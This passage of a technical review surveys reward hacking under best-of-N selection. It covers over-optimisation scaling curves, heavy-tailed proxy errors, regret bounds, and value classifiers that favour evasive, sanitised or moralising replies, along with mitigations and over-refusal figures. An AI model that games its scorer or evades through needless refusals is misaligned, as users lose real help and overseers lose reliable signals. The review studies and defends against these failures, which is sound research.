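where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the base model, and $R$ is the gain over a single draw. The constant $\alpha$ is the initial slope, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the gain turns into a loss. The team chose this formula using pools of up to 1,000 and then tested it on pools of up to 60,000, where it still held.

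The curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. Because KL grows only with the logarithm of N, the decline can extend over a very wide range of N. If the peak is at 25 draws, the gain doesn't return to zero until about 22,000. A developer who tests only moderate values of N may therefore see a plateau and not realise that the gain declines at larger N.

Larger proxy models gave a higher peak and a smaller $\beta$. More training data also raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation, though the team found no simple formula for this. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxy models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped, but training on the same ones four times did not. A 6-billion-parameter base model started with a higher score and gained less than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its score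 peaked at almost the same KL divergence, so the better base model did not make the scorer harder to exploit.

These are averages over many prompts, and the results for a single prompt can be very different. One prompt was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten candidates, the proxy picked "A sponge". With 100 to 1,000, it picked a sentence about a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score and a much lower gold score. With 30,000, it picked a pothole, which the gold model scored slightly above the sponge.

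The main weakness of the design is that the gold model is only a proxy for people. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out any mismatch between labels and what people actually want, a mismatch that may be the larger problem when values are contested.

### What more comparisons can buy

Aouad and colleagues revisited the question of data with newer models. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then ran best-of-N on 128 new prompts with pools of up to 8,192 candidates. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score at any N.

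This peak rose very slowly, in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. Increasing $M$ from 600 to 300,000 raised the peak, and by the fitted curve, raising it by the same amount again would take about 1.2 billion comparisons. For the smallest proxy, $\log M$ fitted almost equally well, and by that curve it would take 150 million. Few developers of a classifier for a single value could collect even the smaller number.

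This happens because a set of $M$ comparisons covers at most $2M$ replies and, in the theory behind the curve, gives no information about any others. The best of $2M$ draws from a normal distribution is about $\sqrt{2\log 2M}$ standard deviations above average, so no scorer trained on those comparisons can achieve a larger gain. Moving further from the base model cannot help after that, and the researchers conclude that the KL budget should grow in proportion to the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons.

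The theory is a simplification, because real reward models generalise to replies they were not trained on. The measurements are more persuasive, and the trend held when the team added enough noise to change a third of the labels. But the labels still came from a reward model, and about a third of the prompts concerned coding.

### When errors remove all the gain

Bell-curve noise makes selection less effective but never useless. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that whether selection still helps depends on how often extreme errors occur. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of very large values falls more slowly than any exponential curve, as it does for incomes.

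Suppose the true value follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and a reply needs a total score of 10 to win. If the errors follow the same bell curve, a reply that scores 10 most likely has a true value of about 5 and an error of about 5, because either one reaching 10 alone is far less probable. High scores therefore still indicate high value. Suppose instead the error exceeds $x$ with probability $1/x^3$, for any $x$ above 1. An error above 10 then occurs in one of every 1,000 replies, while a true value and an error that are both above 5 occur in about two of every billion. Nearly every reply that scores 10 therefore has an ordinary true value and a huge error.

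Kwa and colleagues prove the general result for replies that score above a threshold. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, then as the threshold rises, the average true value of the accepted replies falls back to the base model's average. If the error has a light enough tail and the true value has no upper limit, the average true value grows without limit instead. Best-of-N has no fixed threshold, but a larger pool raises the winning score into the same extreme range.

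Light tails are not enough if the error depends on the true value. In one of the paper's examples, the scorer rates very good and very bad replies exactly but adds noise to the scores of middling ones. The noise has mean zero and light tails, yet middling replies get all the highest scores, and the gain again vanishes. A value classifier could plausibly have this pattern of error, since a bland reply contains little evidence either way.

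Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. Scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model looked roughly like a bell curve, though some results on random tokens were ambiguous. A deliberate search for high-scoring text found sequences well above the average score, but the best one had a probability of around $e^{-1340}$ under the chat model, so best-of-N would practically never draw it. They therefore found no sign of the catastrophic case in these reward models. This makes heavy tails a less likely explanation for the decline in Gao and colleagues' experiment, which Kwa and colleagues suspect came from errors that depended on the true value.

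Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* that bounding the reward reduces reward hacking in methods that steer a model during generation. Those methods respond to the size of the reward, but best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so a bound can change which response it picks only by creating ties.

### Why regret grows with the pool

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) ask how far best-of-N can fall short of an ideal model when we know only the scorer's average error. They fix one prompt and assume that true and proxy rewards both lie between 0 and some maximum $R$. They write $\varepsilon^2$ for the scorer's mean squared error over the base model's replies. Regret is the ideal model's average true reward minus that of the method under study.

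The result also depends on how well the base model covers good replies. Here coverage is a ratio between two distributions, not the chance that a pool contains a good candidate. With $\pi^*$ for the ideal model and $\pi_0$ for the base model,

$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\!\left[\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

If the ideal model draws at random from the best 5% of the base model's replies, each of those becomes 20 times as likely and $C = 20$. A higher figure means that the base model writes such replies more rarely. Once N is somewhat larger than $C$, the regret of best-of-N is at most a constant times

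$$\frac{R\,C\,\log(R/\varepsilon)}{N} + \sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$$

The first term shrinks as the pool grows, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a reply as good as the ideal model's. The second term is the loss from reward hacking. Best-of-N can make a reply up to N times as likely as it is under the base model. If the scorer's errors are concentrated on replies it scores highly, the mean squared error can therefore be N times as large among returned replies as among the base model's.

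In the moralising example, suppose the classifier gives moralising a score of 1 and scores everything else correctly. The mean squared error is 0.01, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.1. The second term is therefore $0.1\sqrt{N}$, which reaches 0.8 at 64 draws and 1, the full width of the scale, at 100. The actual loss at 64 draws was lower, about 0.47, because the formula also has to cover worse cases. Huang and colleagues construct cases in which the loss does grow with $\sqrt{N}$, apart from logarithmic factors.

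Balancing the two terms gives a critical pool size of roughly $(RC/\varepsilon)^{2/3}$, again ignoring logarithmic factors. Even at this N, best-of-N can fall short of an ideal selection method. If the scorer's typical error shrank to a thousandth of its value, the ideal method's guaranteed regret would also shrink to a thousandth, but best-of-N's would shrink only to a hundredth. A worse problem in practice is that both $C$ and $\varepsilon$ vary by prompt and are generally unknown, so a developer can't calculate when to stop sampling.

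The shortfall disappears when the ideal model makes no single reply enormously more likely than the base model does. This is the case for yes-or-no qualities such as "contains the right answer", where the ideal model picks at random among the good replies. For these qualities, a well-tuned best-of-N is about as good as any method can be.

The experiments used mathematics and science questions. For each prompt, the team generated about 20,000 replies and simulated best-of-N by drawing from them. On GSM8K, with the weakest reward model as scorer, accuracy rose and then fell for several base models as N increased, while the average reward kept rising. The next table shows the percentage change in Phi-3-Mini's accuracy between a single draw and best-of-N at N = 8,192. The MMLU questions came only from its mathematics and chemistry sections.

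| Reward model | GSM8K | MMLU | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6% | −5.6% | +3.3% |
| Gemma-based, 2 billion | +4.1% | +7.6% | +15.4% |
| Llama-based, 3 billion | +12.1% | +25.4% | +41.7% |
| ArmoRM, 7 billion | +13.1% | +16.2% | +21.7% |

The practical harm from a large candidate pool depends heavily on the scorer. Only the weakest of the four scorers produced worse results than no selection, and the uncertainty in its MMLU figure is about as large as the loss. The other three still brought gains with over 8,000 candidates. Accuracy may have been higher at some smaller N, but a comparison with a single draw can't show this.

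### Judging by win rate instead

Sriraman and Block argue that mean squared error, which this analysis uses, doesn't suit best-of-N, because multiplying every score by ten changes the error but not which candidate wins. They also question whether an average reward means much when all the evidence about quality comes from comparisons, since a person can say which of two apologies is more sincere but can hardly give either one an exact score.

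They measure success by the win rate, the probability that the selected reply is truly better than a single draw from the base model, with a tie counting as half. The scorer's error becomes the share of random pairs that it puts in the wrong order, $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}}$. The regret in win rate is then at most a constant times

$$N\,\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}}\log(1/\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}}) + \mathcal{E}_M(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_0), \qquad M = \frac{N}{\log(1/\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}})}$$

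The second term measures how much of the ideal model's probability exceeds $M$ times the base model's. For an ideal model that draws from the best 5% of replies, the term is 0.5 at $M = 10$ and zero from $M = 20$ on, because a pool that large reliably contains such replies.

They prove that, in the worst case, no method that only samples and scores replies can beat a well-tuned best-of-N by more than a logarithmic factor. This doesn't contradict Huang and colleagues, whose hardest cases rely on rare replies with a very high true reward. Missing these replies lowers the average reward considerably but loses few comparisons, since a vastly better reply and a slightly better one each count as a single win.

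Sriraman and Block concede that hacking remains when N is too large, because the first term grows with the pool. In the moralising example, too, the selected reply beats a single draw 82% of the time at nine draws, but only 52% at 64 and 8% at 256. Their defence of best-of-N therefore depends on choosing N well, which requires some knowledge of the true value.

The better measure depends on the target value. For tone or tact, where people can do little more than compare replies, the win rate seems reasonable. For harmlessness, it hides how severe the failures are. A slightly curt reply and instructions for making a poison each count as one loss, so a system could have an excellent win rate and still occasionally produce a disastrous reply. The average reward reflects severity if someone can put numbers on it.

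### Accuracy that falls while reward rises

Measurements from 2026 show the same pattern with recent scorers, including the GSM8K experiment by Schweisthal and colleagues. In *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, Lin and Zhang (2026) ran best-of-N on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Skywork-Reward-V2, a strong open reward model. As the number of candidates increased from 2 to 48, accuracy rose and then declined, while the reward of the selected answers kept increasing. Lin and Zhang attribute this to answers whose reasoning is coherent but wrong.

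Even past the peak, selection was more accurate than taking a single answer. In their main comparison, a single answer was right 44.1% of the time, and the answer selected from 64 was right 52.5% of the time. In a case like this, the wasted computation may matter more to a developer than the lost accuracy.

Honesty and kindness have no answer key, so detecting a similar decline in either would require new human judgements of the selected responses at several values of N.

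### Forms specific to value classifiers

An evasive reply to a difficult question is harmless, so even a perfect harmlessness classifier gives it a high score. The problem is the target, which leaves out usefulness.

Reward hacking through evasion also doesn't require many candidates. An exploit that occurs once in 10,000 replies will rarely appear even among 64 candidates, but post-training can make polite evasions common. If 30% of the base model's replies are evasive and the classifier prefers them, best-of-8 returns an evasive reply 94% of the time.

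Sanitised wording and moral vocabulary are different problems, but in both the classifier responds to how the text is worded. A toxicity detector may score a gently worded lie higher than a blunt truth, and a benevolence classifier may score a reply that mentions compassion higher than one that offers help. The evidence is stronger for some of these three forms than for others.

| Form | Documented | Inferred |
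|---|---|---|
| Evasion | In Anthropic's red-teaming study, replies selected for harmlessness were often evasive; Slanina's toxicity scorers sometimes chose vague answers | Evasion becomes more frequent as N grows |
| Sanitised wording | Slanina's scorers chose replies less toxic than those users preferred, including some that hardly answered the question | Selection favours harmful advice in polite language |
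| Moral vocabulary without moral conduct | Classifiers trained on Moral Stories relied partly on telltale words, and some value labels record only that a text mentions a value | Selected replies contain more moral language but no better advice |

The evidence is strongest for evasion, but selecting with a different scorer can make refusals less common. Lin and Zhang tested their systems on harmless questions that sound dangerous, using the same general-purpose reward model as before. The base model refused 6.0% of them, and the best of 64 refused 0.4%. With a smaller base model and another reward model, refusals fell from 1.6% to 0.8%. These reward models were trained on preferences about whole replies, so an unnecessary refusal probably lowered the score. A classifier trained only on harmlessness would not be trained to penalise such refusals.

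The case that selection favors moral vocabulary is the weakest. Classifiers are known to learn such shortcuts, but a shortcut affects selection only if candidates for the same prompt differ in the relevant words. If they all use words like "compassion" and "integrity" to a similar degree, the classifier's preference for those words has little effect on which candidate wins. A developer could check by comparing winning candidates with randomly chosen ones, counting the moral terms in each and asking people which advice they would rather follow.

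### Why training exploits a scorer differently

Best-of-N does not train the base model on the classifier's scores. The program discards the losing candidates after each prompt and leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, so a rare exploit stays just as rare among the candidates however long the system is used.

Training can make such an exploit more common with every round. Suppose a developer trains the model to imitate its own best-of-16 output perfectly, then repeats the process with the new model. A type of reply that always wins goes from 0.01% of outputs to 0.16% after one round, 2.5% after two, 34% after three and 99.9% after four. Selection alone would need a pool of about 65,000 replies to reach 99.9%. Real training is messier, but reinforcement learning also builds each step on the last, so it can make a rare exploit common.

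Selection may not always be safer than reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues found that, as KL divergence increased, reinforcement learning both improved and over-optimised more slowly than best-of-N. They concluded that KL is a poor way to compare the two methods. At equal proxy scores, the curves looked more alike, and reinforcement learning eventually reached a higher gold score.

Over-optimisation also occurs in direct alignment methods, which train a language model directly on preference pairs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the quality of the trained models, as judged by GPT-4, follows the same kind of curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning, $d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$. Correcting for length during training did not remove the over-optimisation and may have made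 it worse.

The contrast between selection and training is also less sharp for the models people use. Most have already been through preference training, often with reward models that share the biases of the scorer now ranking their replies. Such a model may produce flattering or evasive text far more often than a model trained only to predict text. Best-of-N then selects from replies where these exploits are already common, even though selection itself does not train the model.

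## Selection rules that limit reward hacking

In plain best-of-N, raising N makes the pool more likely to contain a good reply, but it also makes selection stricter, so replies with inflated scores are chosen more often. Several remedies let a developer enlarge the pool without making selection stricter. Others keep the same selection rule and try to improve the score.

### Selecting less strictly

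The simplest remedy is to find the N at which true value peaks and stop there. The peak can come early. Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2024), in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, saw performance decline beyond 32 candidates when they had little data for training the reward model. They also cite an experiment in which a quarter of the preference labels were wrong and the decline began after 16 candidates. Tuning N adds no computation at answer time, but a developer usually has to choose one N for all prompts, and the best N differs between prompts.

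Soft best-of-N, the method in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment*, keeps the pool but makes the choice partly random. The program picks candidate $i$ with probability

$$P(i) = \frac{\exp(s_i/\lambda)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j/\lambda)}$$

where $s_i$ is its score and $\lambda$ is a temperature. This is the softmax formula again, applied to whole replies instead of tokens. As $\lambda$ approaches 0, the method becomes ordinary best-of-N. As $\lambda$ grows, it approaches a random pick from the pool, which is no better than a single draw.

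Suppose the program draws five replies to the request for help lying about the missed recital, and the classifier overrates lectures about honesty. The last four columns give each reply's chance of being returned.

| Reply | Score | True value | Best-of-5 | Soft, λ = 0.1 | Soft, λ = 0.5 | Random from top two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lectures the user and offers no help | 0.95 | 0.2 | 100% | 52% | 30% | 50% |
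| Suggests owning up, drafts an apology | 0.91 | 0.9 | 0% | 35% | 28% | 50% |
| Declines and explains why | 0.80 | 0.7 | 0% | 12% | 22% | 0% |
| Drafts a misleading excuse | 0.58 | 0.3 | 0% | 1% | 14% | 0% |
| Drafts the fever lie | 0.06 | 0.0 | 0% | under 0.1% | 5% | 0% |
| **Average true value** | | | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.55 |

All three softer rules do better here because the top score is wrong. If the lecture's true value had been 1, best-of-5 would have achieved 1.00, the soft rule 0.92 or 0.75, and the random pick from the top two 0.95. At the higher temperature, the soft rule also returns the fever lie 5% of the time, even though the classifier scored that reply correctly. That could be worse for harmlessness than the original problem.

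The paper proves that soft best-of-N approaches the exponentially tilted distribution, the one that reinforcement learning aims at, as the pool grows. With scores between 0 and 1, the KL divergence between the two is at most

$$\frac{1}{N}\,\sinh^2\!\Big(\frac{1}{2\lambda}\Big)$$

With 64 draws, this is about 0.02 nats at $\lambda = 0.5$ but 86 nats at $\lambda = 0.1$, which is too large to be informative. The result also concerns only the proxy score. If the scorer rates lectures too highly, the distribution that the method approaches gives them too much probability.

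Choosing the temperature therefore requires evidence about true value. HedgeTune, which Hadi Khalaf and colleagues proposed in 2025, uses a small labelled sample to decide how strongly to follow the score. In *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026) tested what they describe as essentially this method on multiple-choice science questions, with a simulated scorer whose accuracy they could set. They used 200 labelled questions for tuning. When the scorer was right 40% of the time or less, roughly the rate for guessing, the tuned strength fell to zero, so the system ignored the scorer and kept the language model's own accuracy of 63%.

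### Choosing at random from the top

In 2016 Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, a rule for choosing among actions when the measure of their value is unreliable. It ranks the actions that a trusted base distribution would produce and samples from the top fraction $q$. No action can become more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was in the base distribution, however high it scores.

In March 2026, Sriraman and Block proposed a modified best-of-N rule of the same kind. The developer fixes a number $M$, and the program draws $N$ candidates, ranks them and returns one at random from the top $N/M$, rounded up. With $M = 8$ and $N = 64$, it picks from the best eight. If $N$ is no larger than $M$, only the top candidate qualifies, so the rule is ordinary best-of-N.

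Their guarantee concerns the win rate against a single draw. The shortfall from an ideal model is at most a constant times

$$\mathcal{E}_M(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_0) + M\,\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}} + \frac{1}{N}$$

The first term is the loss from capping the increase in any reply's probability at a factor of about $M$. The second is the loss from reward hacking, where $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}}$ is the share of pairs the scorer misorders. This second loss grows with the pool in ordinary best-of-N, but here it depends on $M$, and a larger pool only shrinks the last term.

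The rule lowers the maximum possible win rate. Even with a perfect scorer and an unlimited pool, $M = 8$ gives a win rate of 93.75%, while ordinary best-of-64 would reach 98.5%. Sriraman and Block caution that their variant may be too conservative in practice, because its guarantee does not use any structure in what models have learned. They expect ordinary best-of-N to remain dominant wherever a decline at large N is not a concern. Their argument is entirely mathematical, so nobody yet knows how much the rule would help or hurt with a real reward model.

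Capping the score can produce nearly the same rule. If a developer sets the cap at a score that one reply in $M$ reaches, every candidate that reaches it ties for first place, and breaking ties at random gives each an equal chance of being selected. A cap set too high has almost no effect, so the cap needs as much tuning as $M$.

### Penalising unusual replies

Jinnai and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the scores of replies that were improbable under the base model, because replies that exploit a scorer often are. This mostly failed to improve on plain best-of-N. A reply's probability depends on its exact wording, so "Yes I will do it" and "Yes I'll do it" count as completely different outputs. Probability was also only weakly related to how close a reply's meaning was to the rest of the pool.

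They had more success with an idea from machine translation called minimum Bayes risk, which favours the candidate most similar to all the others. Their program returns the candidate with the highest value of

$$s(y) + \gamma\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} U(y, y_j)$$

where $U$ measures how similar two replies are in meaning and $\gamma$ sets the weight of similarity. At $\gamma = 0$ this is ordinary best-of-N, and at very large values it ignores the score. In the recital pool, say the lecture has an average similarity of 0.45 to the pool and the apology has 0.60. The apology then overtakes the lecture once $\gamma$ exceeds about 0.27.

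Jinnai and colleagues sampled up to 128 replies per prompt from two small language models and scored them with three reward models. They used a stronger reward model as a stand-in for the true value, and the three models' rankings correlated with its rankings at only 0.32 to 0.40. The rule combining reward and similarity outperformed both plain best-of-N and similarity alone in a wide range of settings. Some prompts came from Anthropic's harmlessness data, but the stronger model was a general reward model, so the results show agreement with that model rather than with people's views of harm.

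This penalty protects only against rare exploits. If four of five drafts are variations on the fever lie, and the average similarity is 0.9 for a lie and 0.5 for the apology, the rule selects a lie once $\gamma$ exceeds about 2.

### InferenceTimePessimism

Huang and colleagues designed a rule, InferenceTimePessimism, that directly limits how much more likely selection can make any reply. The name reflects the assumption that high scores on rare replies may be wrong. For scores between 0 and $R$ and a chosen strength $\beta$, the rule works as follows.

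1. Draw $N$ replies and score them.
2. Give each reply the weight $w(y) = \max\{(s(y)-c)/\beta,\;0\}$, choosing the cut-off $c$ so that the weights average 1 over the pool.
3. Go through a set of replies one by one, and accept each with probability $w(y)/W$, where $W = (R-c)/\beta$ is the largest weight possible.
4. Return the first accepted reply. If there is none, return one more draw from the base model.

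In principle the third step uses a fresh set of draws, but the experiments reused the first set and used ordinary best-of-N when the program accepted nothing.

For the five recital replies, with $\beta = 0.1$, the cut-off is 0.72. The weights are 2.3 for the lecture, 1.9 for the apology, 0.8 for the refusal, and zero for the excuse and the lie. In a large pool with equal numbers of these five replies, the program would return the lecture 46% of the time, the apology 38% and the refusal 16%. The average true value is 0.55. Unlike the soft rule, this rule never returns the fever lie.

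Quality doesn't collapse as the pool grows, because the weights have an upper limit that doesn't depend on N. The cut-off can never fall below $-\beta$, so no weight exceeds $1 + R/\beta$. With scores up to 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, selection can make a reply at most 11 times as likely. Drawing more candidates only makes the cut-off more accurate and an acceptance more likely. An exponentially tilted distribution with the same $\beta$ can favour one reply over another by a factor of about 22,000, and imitating it with this kind of sampling could take a correspondingly large number of draws.

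Once $N$ is large enough, the shortfall in average true reward is at most a constant times

$$\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2} + \beta\,C + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{\beta}$$

where $\varepsilon$ and $C$ are again the scorer's typical error and the coverage ratio. A large $\beta$ increases the second term by holding selection back, and a small one increases the third by trusting the scorer too much. Setting $\beta = \varepsilon/\sqrt{C}$ balances them and gives the best rate that any method can guarantee. Quality may still fall from a good result at a smaller pool size, but not below this bound.

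In the tests with Phi-3-Mini and pools of up to 8,192 candidates, the rule changed the weakest scorer's result on GSM8K from a 5.6% loss to a 0.9% gain, and it raised ArmoRM's gain on MMLU from 16% to 21%. Most other differences were small, and many were within the margin of error.

The comparison also favours InferenceTimePessimism, because the team chose the best $\beta$ for it but left best-of-N at 8,192 candidates. Sriraman and Block point out that a well-tuned best-of-N was usually more accurate or needed fewer samples in those experiments. They also prove that InferenceTimePessimism can do much worse than their own rule when the goal is a high win rate.

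### One exploit under different rules

In the earlier moralising example, the average true value under best-of-N peaks at 0.82 and then falls toward zero as the pool grows. For comparison, the next table shows the average true value the other rules reach in the same example with a very large pool.

| Rule | Moderate setting | True value | Strict setting | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft best-of-N | λ = 0.1 | 0.82 | λ = 0.01 | 0.49 |
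| Random from a top fraction | M = 8 | 0.87 | M = 64 | 0.36 |
| InferenceTimePessimism | β = 0.02 | 0.85 | β = 0.001 | 0.63 |

At moderate settings, all three rules match or slightly exceed the best result of ordinary best-of-N, and a large pool does no harm. At strict settings, most of the benefit disappears. With $M = 100$, the random pick would return only moralising replies, because they make up exactly the top 1%. These rules remove the danger of drawing too many candidates, but the developer still has to decide how far to trust the scorer.

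### Several scorers

An ensemble combines several scorers, usually by averaging their scores or taking the lowest. Averaging reduces the effect of an error that only one scorer makes, and taking the lowest means that one low score can rule out a reply. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues tested ensembles of reward models in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). The ensembles reduced reward hacking, and they worked better when the models came from separate pretraining runs than when they differed only in fine-tuning. Even then, some reward hacking remained because all the models made similar errors.

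Wang and colleagues give a formula for this in a simplified setting, where $m$ equally good scorers help choose between a right and a wrong answer and their scores follow bell curves. If the errors of any two scorers have correlation $\eta$, the ensemble is right with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{m}{\sigma^2\,(1+\eta(m-1))}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative bell curve and $\sigma$ is the size of each scorer's errors. With $\sigma = 1$, one scorer is right 84% of the time. Five with independent errors are right 99% of the time, but five with a correlation of 0.5 manage only 90%, and no number of them can exceed about 92%. If every member overrates moralising, taking the lowest score doesn't help either, because no member objects. Reward models that share a base model may be especially prone to this, since Christian and colleagues found that they inherit some of its values.

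Wang and colleagues calibrate a weight for each member instead of treating all members equally. Their program adds up the models' weighted scores and adjusts the weights step by step to raise the average true value on a labelled sample. A weight can become negative if a high score from that model tends to indicate a bad answer. They tested this on GSM8K with four small language models, each of which scored an answer by the probability it assigned to the text. One model at a time generated the candidates, and the researchers used 200 labelled problems to set the weights.

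| Model that wrote the answers | Single answer | Best version of best-of-N | Equal weights | Calibrated weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7% | 59.4% | 55.5% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1% | 63.2% | 56.0% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6% | 75.5% | 71.6% | 76.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5% | 84.5% | 84.3% | 84.3% |

The figures average over pools of 20 to 200 candidates. Calibration added one to three points to the strongest version of best-of-N, except when the strongest model wrote the answers. Much of the performance depended on giving more weight to the more reliable scorers, since equal weights did clearly worse for the three weaker models. For a moral value, people would have to provide the 200 labels, and the weights would reflect their judgement.

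### Selecting by pairwise preferences

Ranking replies by a single score puts them in one order, but a group's preferences may not fit any single order. Suppose one person ranks three replies A, B, C from best to worst, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so no set of scores can reproduce all three majorities.

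*Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) handles such cases with a method called Best-of-Nash. A preference model estimates, for every pair of candidates, how likely people are to prefer one to the other. The program then gives each candidate a probability of being chosen, so that no rival would be expected to beat the choice more than half the time. These probabilities form a Nash equilibrium, a standard idea from game theory. In the example with three people, each reply gets a probability of one third. If one candidate beats all the others, the program returns it.

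Best-of-Nash raised win rates against reference answers on all three datasets in the study. On HelpSteer2, the rate rose from 44% to 69% with 64 candidates. Most of that gain doesn't depend on game theory, since choosing the candidate with the highest average chance of beating the others reached 68%. In one check, that candidate beat every rival in about three quarters of the pools. In a separate comparison using the same training data and underlying model, Best-of-Nash won 68% of the time and reward-based best-of-N won 64%. The evaluation used 100 prompts per dataset and an LLM judge, so this four-point gap could be due to chance.

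Best-of-Nash also takes more computation, since 64 candidates require 2,016 comparisons instead of 64 scores. Its guarantee is weak for ordinary text because the bound grows with a coverage figure that is at least one divided by the probability of the rarest possible reply. That figure is extremely large for anything longer than a few words. How well the method limits reward hacking depends on the preference model. If that model rates moralising above every alternative, the equilibrium is to moralise. Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge that their method can inherit such biases. They also mention a different approach, published by Zhuohao Yu and colleagues in 2026, that uses cautious lower estimates of each candidate's value.

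### Rejecting the whole pool

Every rule so far returns a reply, even when none in the pool is acceptable. A program can abstain if it has a minimum acceptable score, but ordinary reward models don't define one. Adding 10 to all their scores would leave every predicted preference unchanged, so a score of zero has no particular meaning.

The "reject all" option that Rho and Lee gave annotators fixes the zero point. In their model, the probability that an annotator chooses reply $i$ from $J$ replies is

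$$\frac{\exp(s_i)}{1+\sum_{j=1}^{J}\exp(s_j)}$$

and the 1 in the denominator represents rejecting everything. For two replies that score 1 and −1, the annotator picks the first 67% of the time, the second 9%, and neither 24%. The standard for acceptance can vary by prompt, so a factual question may demand more than a request for a poem.

Their film-review test shows why a larger pool can't replace this option. With plain best-of-N, the number of unacceptable replies that got through more than doubled as N rose from 1 to 32. Even the cautious setting of their method can't stop an exploit that the scorer mistakenly rates above zero, and each further batch gives such a reply another chance to appear.

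The main drawback is the need for new annotation, though some existing data already contains the necessary signal. For example, annotators for HelpSteer2-Preference could mark both replies as invalid, but its developers removed those cases before training. Rho and Lee warn against balancing the data so that rejections are as common as choices, because this would shift the zero point.

### What a developer needs beforehand

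| Method | What to set | What to know or collect first | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned N | N | True values for selected replies at several N | Mathematics, general preference |
| Soft best-of-N, with hedging | Temperature | A small labelled sample | Theory; science questions with a simulated scorer |
| Random from a top fraction | M | Scorer's pairwise error, or labels for tuning | Theory |
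| Similarity bonus | γ | Development prompts and a similarity measure | General preference, including harmlessness prompts |
| InferenceTimePessimism | β | Scorer's error and coverage, or labels for tuning | Mathematics, science |
| Calibrated mixture | One weight per scorer | About 200 labelled prompts | Mathematics, science |
| Best-of-Nash | N | A pairwise preference model | Summaries, general preference |
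| Abstention | Acceptance threshold | Annotations that include "reject all" | Film-review sentiment |

None of these experiments used human moral labels to measure whether a rule prevents reward hacking. Jinnai and colleagues' study comes closest with its harmlessness prompts, but it used a reward model to evaluate the responses.

Most of the rules reweight the same candidates, so a developer could run the missing test by having people label one set of candidate pools and then trying every setting on it. With 200 prompts and 64 candidates each, that would take at most 12,800 labels. The test would reveal common failures such as evasion but could easily miss rare ones. An exploit that occurs once in 10,000 replies would appear about once in the labeled set, but over a million live prompts, best-of-64 would draw it in about 6,400 pools.

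## Experiments on moral text, harmless dialogue and game-playing agents

Much of the evidence that selection can make text or conduct more moral comes from experiments between 2020 and 2022, with models far weaker than today's. LaMDA and Sparrow, both from 2022, combined selection with training. Four other experiments on stories and dialogue varied how the program chose among a model's outputs without changing the model, so their results are better evidence about selection.

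### Moral actions for short stories (2020)

Classifiers for the Moral Stories dataset relied partly on telltale words and happy endings. Emelin and colleagues also used the dataset to fine-tune BART, a 2019 language model, to write a character's action when given a norm, a situation and the character's intention. For each story, the model had to write one action that respected the norm and one that broke it, with both fulfilling the intention.

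For best-of-N, the program sampled ten candidate actions and returned the one a classifier rated most likely to be of the required kind. The classifier took the norm, situation and intention as input along with the action. Three crowd workers then rated each output in a fixed set of 200. The scores run from 0 to 1.

| Method | Fit to the norm | When the target was moral | When the target was immoral | Fulfils the intention |
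|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single action | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| Best of ten | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Best of ten with refinement | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.82 |

Selection raised the fit to the norm by 17 points, and the actions remained coherent and fulfilled the intention about as often as before. The first two rows used the same generator, and the test norms differed from those in training, so this is fairly clean evidence that a classifier can select for a moral norm.

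The result is still well below what ten draws might achieve. If each draw had a 66% chance of producing a fitting action for every prompt, nearly every pool of ten would contain one. Either the classifier often picked the wrong candidate, or BART hardly ever wrote a fitting action for some of the norms. The second explanation may apply to the story about keeping pets on a leash. The winning "moral" action had James take his border collie on a short walk every day but didn't mention a leash, perhaps because none of the ten candidates did.

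The refinement step tries to fix this by changing the prompt between rounds.

1. Draw ten actions and keep the one with the highest score.
2. Draw ten possible consequences of that action and keep the most plausible.
3. Draw ten new actions, this time with that consequence in the prompt, and return the one with the highest score.

In the leash story, this produced an action where James buys a leash and uses it on a long walk. Taking consequences into account may have helped, but refinement also used 30 generations instead of ten, and Emelin and colleagues did not compare it with best-of-30. With 200 outputs, the six-point difference between the last two rows could also be partly due to chance.

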